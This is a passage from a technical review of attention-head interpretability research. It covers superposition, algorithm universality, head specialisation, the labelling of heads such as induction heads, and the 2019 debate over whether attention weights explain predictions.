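For A, token 1 contributes $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 2 = 1$ and token 2 contributes $0.4 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 2 = 0$. For B, token 1 contributes 0 and token 2 contributes 1. Together, the heads read A only from token 1 and B only from token 2, even though each head splits its attention between both tokens. A retrained copy could get the same totals from one head that attends only to token 1 and another that attends only to token 2. Comparing the two copies' attention patterns would then understate how similar their computations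 are.

The study's own measure, effective subspace attention, rests on the same principle. It combines the attention patterns with the OV circuits into a single number for what reaches a subspace. The measure recovers the predicted computation even where the individual patterns can't be interpreted. The theory supplies the right subspaces for this task, but researchers would have to find them before using the measure on a language model.

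*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes another small model in which heads share work. The model has one layer and two heads, which solve a task perfectly by interfering with each other. What the model copies from one token depends on other tokens that the head attending to that token ignores.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports that 45 trained models combined evidence in the same way. Each had two attention layers, only one of which affected the result, and that layer's attention pattern depended only on position. The layer added the two tokens' vectors with nearly equal weight, so tokens that agreed shifted the result towards their shared value, and tokens that disagreed cancelled out. Because the pattern was the same whatever the tokens were, it could not show which result a model had reached.

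### Do different models learn the same algorithm?

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on group composition, a task whose solution is well understood. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, so that combining two elements amounts to multiplying their matrices. A group usually has several such sets of matrices, called representations. The networks shared this general method but differed in which representations they used, so the result supports only weak universality.

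In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues argued that the method itself can vary. Their task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: 5 + 9 gives 2 on a 12-hour face. Their two algorithms both place the numbers around a circle:

- Clock adds the angles. The hours 5 and 9 are at 150° and 270°, which add up to 420°, or 60° past a full turn. That is the position of 2.
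- Pizza averages the two points. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle also gives 420°.

The midpoint moves closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, and when they are opposite each other it is at the centre and has no direction. A model that uses Pizza therefore needs more than one circle, arranged so that numbers opposite each other on one are not opposite on another. To average the two numbers, attention only has to weight them equally, so this algorithm requires a uniform pattern, which many readers would dismiss.

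*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, describes this result as an influential counterexample to universality. The result suggested that finding circuits in larger models might be much harder than researchers had hoped. A 2026 study led by Moisescu-Pareja, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, concludes instead that common training methods produce similar circuits. The researchers grouped all the neurons that take part in one representation, treated each group as a single geometric object, and compared hundreds of circuits statistically.

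Researchers disagree about whether models share an algorithm even for adding two numbers, partly because the answer depends on what they compare. For example, two models can differ neuron by neuron and still have representations of the same shape. None of this work measures how often language models share mechanisms, and the possible algorithms for language models are unknown.

### Why heads specialise in stages

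Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed a task simple enough that they could derive the whole course of training mathematically. Each text is a list of tokens, which are vectors with $D$ entries. All the tokens contain noise, and one also contains a signal made from a few hidden directions that are the same in every text. The model must return the token that contains the signal. Each head $h$ has one learned vector $k_h$ and scores a token $x$ by the dot product $x \cdot k_h$. The model applies the softmax to these scores and averages the outputs of its heads.

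In one version, the signal always contains a first direction, plus a second whose sign is positive in half the texts and negative in the rest. Training then has two phases:

1. All heads move together towards the first direction. The time this takes doesn't grow with $D$.
2. The heads then separate along the second direction, because a head that favours the positive sign is bad at finding the negative one. The time before they separate grows with the logarithm of $D$.

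In a simulation with two heads and 10,000 dimensions, the first phase began at about time 1 in the theory's units, and the heads began to separate only at about time 10. For signals with more directions, the heads specialise in several steps, and the structure of the signal determines their order.

The heads start out interchangeable, so only the random starting weights and the noise in training can separate them. Chance decides which head takes which role, and the exact time of the split varies between runs. This offers a simple explanation for why heads with the same number do different jobs in retrained copies of a language model, while particular kinds of head still appear at roughly the same stage of training.

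*Attention Head Specialization* (2026) finds that attention heads in a similar model specialise through abrupt transitions as training data increases. If this holds more widely, two models with the same architecture could have quite different kinds of head because one was trained on less data.

The theory also explains why redundant heads harm performance. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when it has no useful role, and the model averages the resulting noise into its answer. Learned value weights can shrink a head's output, but only by the same factor on every input. Sagitova and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax is generally suboptimal here. Their alternative, Bayes-softmax, normalises the weights across all heads, so a head can contribute on some inputs and barely contribute on others. It reaches the lowest possible error on this task.

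This model leaves out the many layers, learned value matrices and text-dependent queries of real transformers. Its account of specialisation plausibly applies to language models, but still needs to be tested on them.

### Patterns that predict behaviour on unseen data

The best evidence in favour of reading attention patterns comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025). They asked whether a model's attention patterns on familiar inputs predict which rule it will follow on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small models to classify strings with one type of bracket, varying the number of layers (one to three), heads, weight decay, starting weights and data order.

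A model could fit the training data by accepting all strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or by accepting only properly nested strings, because every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The test strings, such as "())(()", had equal numbers of each bracket but were not properly nested, so a model's answers showed which rule it followed. All the models were at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, but on the test strings they fell into distinct clusters. Most of the clustered models followed one of the two rules. A few one-layer models judged a test string by its first bracket, a shortcut they did not use on the other strings.

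Li and colleagues then looked at how much attention the final position gave to each bracket. They called a position a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by that point. In "())(()", only the third position is a violation. They classed a head as hierarchical if its attention weights separated violations from all other positions on at least 80% of the strings that contained both. They identified these heads using only familiar strings.

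Models with at least one hierarchical head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings. One-layer models never had such heads and never learned the rule, but the association also held separately among two-layer and three-layer models, so depth doesn't explain it. Predictions were better with attention patterns than with training settings alone, and the method also worked on models that weren't used to fit the predictor.

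Li and colleagues also forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions and retested the models, with less intuitive results. Some hierarchical heads consistently attend more to violations, and models with these heads got worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected. The more common type, which they call sign-matching heads, attends to violations only if the final bracket is itself a violation. Models with these heads got better at rejecting badly nested strings, so the attention patterns that most often reflected the nesting rule had made models worse at applying it. Ablating single heads gave the same qualitative result.

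An attention pattern can therefore predict what a model will do without helping to cause it. The pattern may be a by-product of learning the rule, or a mechanism that goes wrong on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the sign-matching heads did begin to favour violations consistently on the test strings. Biderman and colleagues cite this study among those that confirmed a link between a mechanism and a behaviour, but for the most common kind of head, the study confirmed only a correlation.

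The effects of the ablations also depended on the data. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on the test strings. The effects in the two settings were only weakly correlated (0.24). If ablating a head has no effect on ordinary inputs, that is weak evidence that the head does nothing, because other parts of the model may compensate only on those inputs.

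Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 models that turned English statements into questions. For example, a model had to turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In training, moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main clause's auxiliary always gave the same answer. Some models had a head that put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of the training examples. These models tended to choose the main auxiliary on new sentences where the two rules disagreed. Ablating the heads changed almost nothing, so here too the attention pattern helped predict which rule a model followed but apparently didn't cause the model to follow it.

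The method requires many models whose behaviour on unusual inputs is already known, because researchers use them to learn which patterns are informative. Developers of large language models can't train hundreds of copies, and they rarely know in advance which rules a model might have learned. Li and colleagues also expect individual heads to matter less in larger models.

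## Reading a head from its attention on text

Li and colleagues could learn which attention patterns predict behaviour because they had trained hundreds of models. Someone studying a large language model usually has one model and some text. Researchers commonly run the text through the model, look at where a head attends, and name the head after what it seems to do.

### How heads get their names

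The simplest tool is a heat map, which shows one head's attention pattern on one passage, with stronger colours for larger weights. It works well for patterns with an obvious shape, such as the line just below the diagonal that appears for a previous-token head. But GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so there are 144 maps for every passage, and a reader can study only a few closely.

Template scores automate the search. The researcher writes a rule $T$ that says where a head of the wanted type should attend from each position $i$, then averages the attention that goes there:

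$$S_T(h) = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\,\sum_{j \in T(i)} A_h(i,j)$$

Here $I$ is the set of positions where the rule applies. For previous-token heads, $T(i)$ contains only position $i-1$. For induction heads, it contains every position that comes directly after an earlier copy of token $i$. The chance level, which is the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly, depends on the text. Olsson and colleagues measured prefix matching on 25 random tokens repeated four times. Chance on that text is about 0.03, so a score of 0.5 is far above it.

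However, the average doesn't show how a head's attention varies from token to token. A head scores 0.5 on the previous-token template if it always puts half its attention on the previous token, or if it puts all its attention there for half the tokens and none for the rest. In the second case, the head may be doing something quite different on the remaining tokens.

Another method is to sort passages by the largest attention weight a head produces in them, then read the ones at the top. This can reveal behaviour that nobody had written a template for, but the top passages are not a representative sample. Suppose a head does one job in 1% of passages, with weights near 0.95, and another in 30% of passages, with weights near 0.6. Among 10,000 passages, the top 100 would all show the rarer job. HeadVis, a tool built by Luger and colleagues, groups passages into bands by their largest weight,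 so users can also read passages with lower maximum weights.

The most detailed method breaks an attention score down into features, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to something recognisable, such as "the current token is 1". Researchers learn a large dictionary of features by training a second network to rebuild the model's vectors from a few features at a time. If $u_a$ is the direction of feature $a$ and $f_a(i)$ is how strongly it is active at position $i$, then $x_i \approx \sum_a f_a(i)\,u_a$, and the score before the softmax becomes

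$$\frac{x_iW_QW_K^\top x_j^\top}{\sqrt d} \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\,\frac{u_aW_QW_K^\top u_b^\top}{\sqrt d}$$

Each term pairs one feature at the attending position with one at the attended position, so the largest terms suggest why the score is high. For the head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", the largest term paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound.

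Attribution leaves out whatever the dictionary fails to capture. It also explains one score at a time, while the attention weight depends on how that score compares with all the others in the row. For example, a head could attend to A when A is present and to B otherwise, by giving A a higher score. Luger and colleagues note that their analyses would miss any rule of this kind.

### Grammar heads and positional baselines

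The best-known early example of naming heads is *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), by Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues. They used sentences in which people had marked the grammatical links between words. For each word, they found the other word that a head attended to most and counted how often the two had a particular grammatical link. One head connected direct objects to their verbs, such as "soup" to "cooked" in "cooked the soup", with about 87% accuracy.

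That figure has to be compared with a positional baseline, because a verb often comes two words before its object. Always picking the word two places back is right about 40% of the time, so the head clearly does more than count positions. For some other relations, the best head had almost no advantage over such a rule. When one noun modifies the next, as in "stock market", it was barely better than always picking the next word. Without the baseline, both heads would have seemed to track grammar.

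In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Linguistic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) compared individual heads with simple positional baselines and also built complete parse trees from a head's attention. They found specialist heads that did significantly better than the baselines on some grammatical relations, but no generalist head that parsed whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline. Further training on a grammar task or a reasoning task did not substantially change the relations they could extract.

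Both studies support modest descriptions, such as "this head usually attends from objects to their verbs". They don't show that BERT uses these heads to process grammar, since nobody changed the heads and watched the output. Each label also describes a head's attention only for the words to which the relation applies. A head that links objects to verbs also attends from every other word, and an accuracy score for direct objects doesn't measure that attention.

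### Narrow prompts and ordinary text

The same problem is worse when researchers choose prompts to elicit one behaviour. Christopher Olah of Anthropic, who worked on the papers that introduced induction heads, describes an early attempt to learn how a language model does arithmetic by running it only on arithmetic expressions. He quickly saw interesting patterns and began to form an explanation. The explanation failed when he went back to the full range of training text, because the components he had identified were doing other things, often mainly other things. He describes the investigation as very casual. Luger and colleagues looked for the same problem more carefully in heads that earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5 had named.

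The line-width head helps the model track how long a line is, but it also links the two halves of years and the pieces of long words. To check whether these are three behaviours or one, the researchers took the token pairs for which the head writes the most and plotted its queries, keys and outputs along their few directions of greatest variation. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in every plot. The researchers use such plots to generate hypotheses rather than test them, because clusters can differ along directions that don't affect the attention scores. Here, though, the plots are consistent with the tokens, and together they are good evidence that the head has several roles.

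A label can correctly describe what a head does but be wrong about which inputs it applies to. The model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, and feature attributions on individual examples were consistent with the head joining the halves of any such year. But when Luger and colleagues put each year into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The description is right for 987 of the 1,000 years, and the 13 exceptions are recent years that modern text probably mentions more often than most. Neither reading examples nor attributing them to features had revealed this limit.

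The answer-selection head is harder to describe. Earlier work found it by studying multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct option and copies its label. None of its top-ranked passages contained a multiple-choice question, so "answer selection" is a poor description of what the head usually does. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because such questions are a small part of the training text and a whole head is unlikely to be used only for them.

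The plots that separated the roles of the line-width head showed only one continuous cloud for this head, so Luger and colleagues compared features instead. In a multiple-choice question, a dialogue between two speakers and a sentiment classification task, the OV circuit always copied content from the attended position. The QK circuit matched a feature for "this is the relevant content" with one for "about to produce that content", but the particular features differed in each case. The researchers then multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that the weights map to nearly the same direction. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, which are almost perpendicular in the residual stream before this multiplication. For a year feature in the line-width head, the same method found only features about years.

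Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one very general role, identifying what the text is about to mention again and copying it. They aren't fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. This is a serious limitation, because almost any word that a text repeats is relevant in some sense, so it is hard to say what kind of example would count against the hypothesis.

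### A rule that held in 98% of test sentences

Another head in the middle layers shows that a rule can work well on designed sentences and still describe ordinary text poorly. The tokens it attended from and to most strongly were mostly places, with some people and team names. The head did not consistently link teams to their players, as these tokens might suggest. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", although Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In sentences the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

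One attention head seemed to pick out whatever didn't belong. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all of them were in one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head whose attention didn't depend on where the cities were would do this about 20% of the time.

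They also looked for the rule in the QK circuit. They computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city from short, separate prompts, then subtracted the average query and the average key. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar (0.17), so the head's weights reverse the relationship. This strongly supports the rule because it comes from different prompts and doesn't depend on word order in the test sentences.

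It also corrects the impression from the heat map that the head raises the foreign city's score. The query has little effect on the scores of foreign cities and lowers those of the country's own, which is why the researchers call the behaviour "same-set suppression". Because the softmax depends on relative scores, lowering the domestic cities' scores increases the foreign city's share of attention. Suppose the four domestic cities each have a score of −2 and the foreign city has a score of 0. If we ignore all the other tokens, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention and each domestic city gets 9%.

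Luger and colleagues then went back to ordinary text and found that this rule fitted it poorly. Some examples had nothing to do with places. In others, the head linked places in the same region with no odd one out. They conclude that they have isolated part of what the head does with places.

One of the puzzling examples, the passage about a trip to Zambia in which the head attends from "Ivory" to "a", turned out to be related to the rule. The only earlier token connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, so the researchers looked for a head that attended from "a" to that word. They used HeadVis, which can rank every head by how strongly it attends between two chosen positions, and found one in an earlier layer. Its OV circuit writes the same Zambia features that the later head's keys pick up.

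The researchers also tried other place names in the same passage. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.10, much as replacing it with Zambia did. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. This fits a rule about places that don't belong, since the head attended to "a" more strongly from most foreign countries than from Zambia. But the rule doesn't explain why the weight from "Ivory" was more than three times that median.

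Designed sentences can show that a head follows a rule under the right conditions, but not how much of the head's activity the rule covers, because the researcher chose the conditions. Measuring that coverage requires counting everything the head does in a broad sample of ordinary text.

### Counting the roles of a head

Researchers tried such a count on a small model with four attention-only layers. While studying how it completes the documentation of Python functions, they had noticed that one head, number 4 in layer 1 (counting from zero), behaved like an induction head in one part of the prompt and like a rough previous-token head in another. They then collected about 5 million rows of that head's attention pattern from 5,000 samples of training text, and assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the pattern.

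The most common behaviour was attention to a few preceding tokens. The next most common were rows in which the head attended only to the markers at the start and end of the text, which the researchers count as inactive, and rows that fitted none of their categories. For two tokens made of a line break and some indentation, about 87% of rows fell outside the categories. Many of these rows seemed to follow a rule the researchers hadn't defined in advance, in which the head attends from one indented line break to another with a larger indent. A template score for induction or for the previous token would not have detected this rule.

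They also tested whether the model depended on three of the behaviours. For each one they wrote 50 to 120 prompts with an obvious next token. They then replaced the head's attention at the relevant position with a pattern that attends only to the start marker:

| Behaviour | Obvious token ranked first, head intact | Ranked first, attention replaced | Mean probability, intact | Mean probability, replaced |
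|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Larger indent | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Preceding tokens | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Replacing the attention at other positions had little effect, so the damage comes from what the head does at that point in the prompt. This is good evidence that one head can have several roles, all of which matter to the model's predictions. The prompts were again designed to elicit each behaviour, so the table doesn't show how much each role matters in ordinary code.

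In 2024, a second group inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by hand, starting from what the heads write instead of where they attend. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of features, on the combined outputs of the layer's 12 heads. Each feature's direction splits into 12 parts, one for each head, and the length of a part indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. For each head, an annotator read examples of the ten features with the longest parts and judged whether those features were related.

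In 14 heads (about 10%), all ten features seemed to belong together. Eight more had only one or two exceptions, and four had exactly two kinds of features. The researchers conclude that over 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks. They confirmed this for one head in layer 10, whose features suggested that it both copies numbers and completes web addresses. Removing it increased the model's error on both tasks far more than removing the other heads in that layer did.

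The 90% figure depends on how the annotator classified borderline heads. Counting the eight heads with minor exceptions as having a single role would reduce it to 85%. Another head's ten features each raise the probability of words that suit a certain context. The researchers counted it as having several roles because some of the contexts were unrelated, but they acknowledge that it could be a single, general "context" head. Looking at only ten features per head biases the figure downward, since a head's less prominent roles may not appear among them.

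The length of a feature's part also doesn't reflect how often the feature is active. A head that does one thing almost all the time and nine others very rarely could be among the 90%. The inspection therefore gives good reason to expect that a typical head has more than one role, but it doesn't show how the head's activity divides among them.

A head with several roles is less of a problem for the model than for someone reading its attention patterns. A neuron writes along a single direction in the residual stream, so if it has two unrelated meanings, later layers can distinguish them only by using the activity of other neurons. A head's output can vary along many directions, 64 in GPT-2 small, so it can write the results of different roles in different directions, which later layers can separate. Luger and colleagues therefore argue that a head can be polysemantic without superposition,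 in which features are stored in overlapping combinations of components. They also suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, none of which is interpretable alone, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

This suggests looking for roles inside a head. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used singular value decomposition to split each head's QK and OV matrices. This method expresses a matrix as a sum of parts that each read one direction and write one direction. They gave each part a weight between 0 and 1, then trained the weights to keep the model's predictions on a task the same while switching off as many parts as possible. They report that a few parts were enough to preserve the predictions, and that heads with well-known labels, such as the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, contain several overlapping subfunctions.

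Every matrix has such a decomposition, even a random one, so the existence of separate parts isn't evidence that they have separate roles. Evidence has to come from changing the weights of individual parts and observing the effect. Ahmad and colleagues did this and found, for example, that some parts consistently shift the model towards "he" or "she". But they chose the parts using three narrow tasks, so this method can also miss what a head does on other text.

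### Are induction heads mainly induction heads?

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue from December 2023, one participant cites induction heads as a sign that models have real structure that people can understand. That argument would be weaker if these heads mostly did something other than induction on ordinary text.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, suggested to Olah that the original account of induction heads also relied on studying a component on a limited kind of text, and that the heads do an unknown amount of other work by other mechanisms. The commenter thought this was the same kind of problem as in studies of name completion, but smaller, because repeated text is far more common than the prompts used in those studies.

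The commenter's evidence came from experiments at Redwood Research, which reported in its *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* that the induction heads in a small model use information from various paths through the network, not only from previous-token heads and embeddings. Causal scrubbing replaces the activations that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs, then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

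Olah replied that he moderately disagreed. He thinks most induction heads are at least "primarily induction heads", though some may also have other roles. His main argument is that people mistake an imprecise description of a component for evidence that the component does several things. Suppose someone calls a neuron a golden retriever detector, and it turns out to respond to floppy ears on several breeds of dog. The neuron still has only one role, which the label described incorrectly. In his view, the Redwood results refine the description of induction heads in the same way. He adds that he and his colleagues had always expected some induction heads to match more than one preceding token.

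He also conceded that he and his colleagues had misunderstood the induction heads in their two-layer model because of a bug in a software library he had written. He acknowledged that his evidence that these heads mainly do induction comes from looking at their behaviour on many random text samples, which he had not done very rigorously. The commenter later agreed that the causal scrubbing results were not really about the question in dispute.

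The scrubbing experiments measure how completely a simple mechanism explains a head's contribution, so a head could fall short on that measure even if it is only doing a richer form of induction. GPT-2 small has heads that fit this description. In the inspection of its 144 heads, two induction heads in layer 5 seemed to differ in how much text they match, so the researchers tested them on passages with a long repeated sequence. When they changed the passages so that only one preceding token matched, the first head's induction score fell from about 0.55 to about 0.05, while the second head still scored about 0.45. Calling the first a "long-prefix induction head" makes its label more precise without adding an unrelated role.

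The same inspection gives mixed evidence on whether the known induction heads do other things. For one head in layer 6, all ten of the top features involved induction. But the annotator identified only two of the three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6 from their features. The third may mainly do something else, or its features may not capture what it does.

Tests on random tokens may also find too many induction heads. *Some common confusion about induction heads* argues that random text removes every meaningful relationship except repetition, so induction is one of the few useful things left for a head to do. A head with a more complicated role on ordinary text might therefore fall back on induction when the text is random. Olsson and colleagues had already seen a version of this. Some heads that score as induction heads on random tokens can also follow a translation when given the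 same sentence in two languages, even where the word order differs. Whether such a head has one broad role or two depends on how broadly one defines induction.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* removed the 32 heads of Llama-2-7B that scored highest for copying individual tokens, then tested the model on readable prose. The model tended to paraphrase passages it would previously have repeated exactly, for instance by writing "times" instead of "cases". These heads therefore matter for exact copying outside random text. The experiment doesn't rule out other roles, since it used passages where copying was natural.

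Olah's view is plausible for many induction heads, and the evidence against it is weaker than it first appeared. But "primarily" is a claim about quantity, and nobody in the exchange had measured it. A direct test would run the heads that pass the behavioural definition on a random sample of training text, then measure how much of their effect on the model's predictions comes from positions where they attend by induction. The study of the four-layer model did roughly the first half of this test for a single head, and induction was not that head's most common behaviour.

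### Early layers and positional roles

Labels have been most reliable for heads in early layers and for roles that depend only on position. Luger and colleagues find that attention patterns are typically less readable in the middle layers than in the early ones. The induction heads they found in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match on meaning, sound or structure. Fewer layers have mixed information across positions before it reaches an early head, so the words that head attends to are a better guide to what it is using.

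GPT-2 small shows a similar difference, although the decline isn't steady. Features in layers 0 to 3 were mostly about single tokens and short phrases. Layers 5 and 6 were the hardest to interpret. Features then became more abstract up to layer 9, and in the last layer they were again mostly about grammar and word completion. These judgements are about the heads' outputs, so they support the observations about attention patterns with a different kind of evidence.

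"Previous-token head" is the most reliable label. Olah considers the previous-token head a clearer case than the induction head, especially in larger models. All ten features of one head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small fitted the label. In Scherlis's tests on a two-layer model, the previous-token rule explained far more of a head's contribution than the simple induction rule did. A positional rule is also easy to check because it makes a definite prediction for every token.

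An early or positional head can still have several roles. The line-width head and the head with three tested behaviours in the four-layer model are both in early layers, and their roles were easy to find because their attention patterns were so readable. When the line-width head joins the parts of a word or a year, it attends to the previous token. On text with many long words and dates, it would therefore get a moderate previous-token score without following a positional rule. Scoring it separately on tokens that begin a new word would distinguish it from a true previous-token head, which attends to the previous token there too.

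## Changing the attention weights and watching the output

Most studies that label heads don't run the direct test of changing the attention weights to see whether the output changes. Researchers first did this systematically in 2019, in a dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. By then, many papers had highlighted the most attended words in a text and presented them as the reasons for the model's decision.

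The models in this dispute were mostly not transformers. They were text classifiers with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads words in order and updates a running state. The usual version, a bidirectional LSTM, reads the text forwards and backwards, so the vector $h_t$ that it produces for word $t$ also carries information about the surrounding words. The attention layer gives each word one weight $\alpha_t$, and the model predicts from the weighted average:

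$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Such a model has one row of attention weights for each text, so nobody has to choose which head or layer to read.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both claims on seven binary classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, and on question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

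"Attention is not Explanation" measured a word's importance in two ways, by the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word and by how much the prediction changed when the word was left out. It then compared each resulting ranking with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. With an LSTM, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on one class of newsgroup posts to 0.47 on patients without diabetes. On short film reviews it was about 0.40, meaning the rankings agreed on about 70% of word pairs.

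Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. Noise among the many words that hardly matter affects both measures, so it probably doesn't explain attention's low correlations alone. Attention correlated much more strongly with gradients, at 0.48 to 0.84, when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately.

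Next, they kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed and shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. In many cases the median change in the prediction was small, even when the original weights had a strong peak on one word. They also searched for adversarial weights $\tilde\alpha$ that differ as much as possible from the original ones but give nearly the same prediction:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde\alpha), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

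"Attention is not Explanation" searched for adversarial attention weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while changing the output by no more than $\epsilon$. It measured the difference in weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that share no words. It measured the change in output by total variation distance (TVD), which is the change in predicted probability when there are two classes. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, the search often found weights close to the maximum JSD. In one negative film review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the adversarial attention highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive in both cases.

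The main exception was the diabetes task. When a discharge summary showed that the patient had diabetes, moving the attention changed the prediction, probably because a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth, and that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

### Removing the most attended items

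Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, ignoring how the encoder produced them. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the classifier again. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would have shrunk to a size that never occurred in training.

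Their classifiers sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. In the main model, the last attention layer weights whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. Removing the most attended sentence nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the model's decision. This is partly because documents are repetitive, and any of several sentences can show that a question is about sport.

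Serrano and Smith therefore removed items from the top of the ranking down until the decision flipped. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. Ranking by attention often took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight usually took fewer still. In 10 of their 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking gave a smaller set than attention in more than half of the documents. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, a milder conclusion than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper.

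### Why the predictions barely moved

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explained the small changes in output by rewriting the classifier's equation. Because the last step before $\sigma$ is linear, the model's score is an attention-weighted average of the scores that each word's vector would get alone. If the LSTM has spread the same evidence to every position, these scores are nearly equal and no choice of weights can change the average much.

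Here is an invented example for the review "a dull film". The original weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the shuffled ones are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1:

| | Score of "a" | Score of "dull" | Score of "film" | Probability of positive, original | Probability of positive, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder spreads the evidence | −3.0 | −3.2 | −2.9 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Encoder keeps words separate | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

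In the first row, attention is focused on the right word, "dull", but the attention weights have almost no effect on the prediction. The word still caused the prediction, through all three vectors.

Tutek and Šnajder then added a penalty during training that kept each word's vector close to its embedding. On short film reviews, this hardly changed the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall), which was 84.2 without the penalty and 83.5 with it. But shuffling the attention after training lowered the score by 18.0 points with the penalty, compared with 5.0 without it. On longer reviews, the drop grew from 13.4 points to 43.3. This is strong evidence that the encoder's mixing of information between words had made the weights unimportant.

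Their results also show that the weights of ordinary models mattered more than the 2019 examples suggest. Shuffling the weights lowered an unmodified model's score by 22.4 points at telling two kinds of anaemia apart. On the diabetes task, every change they made to the weights reduced the F1 score to zero.

### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the adversarial weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights for each text separately, so they had not shown that any model would produce them. The task also made such weights easy to find, because they only had to sum to one and preserve a single score. For an average review of 179 tokens in one dataset,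 that leaves 177 degrees of freedom.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether learned attention improved the classifiers' performance by training versions with equal attention weights. On news articles, these versions had an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention. They dropped the two news datasets because a model that performs about as well without learned attention can't be used to test whether attention explains predictions.

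"Attention is not not Explanation" also trained eight copies of each model from different random seeds, to measure how much attention varies without adversarial training. On short film reviews, the copies attended to much the same words. On the notes of patients without diabetes, attention varied a great deal between copies, so it is less impressive that adversarial training could also produce very different attention there. If copies that perform the same task highlight different words in a patient's notes, the highlighted words may reflect one copy's computation, but they are poor evidence about the patient.

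To make a fairer adversary, they trained a whole second model to match the first model's predictions while attending elsewhere. Its loss for each text has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, D(\alpha_a, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original model, $D$ measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. Such adversaries exist, but their attention differed less from the original than the weights found one text at a time.

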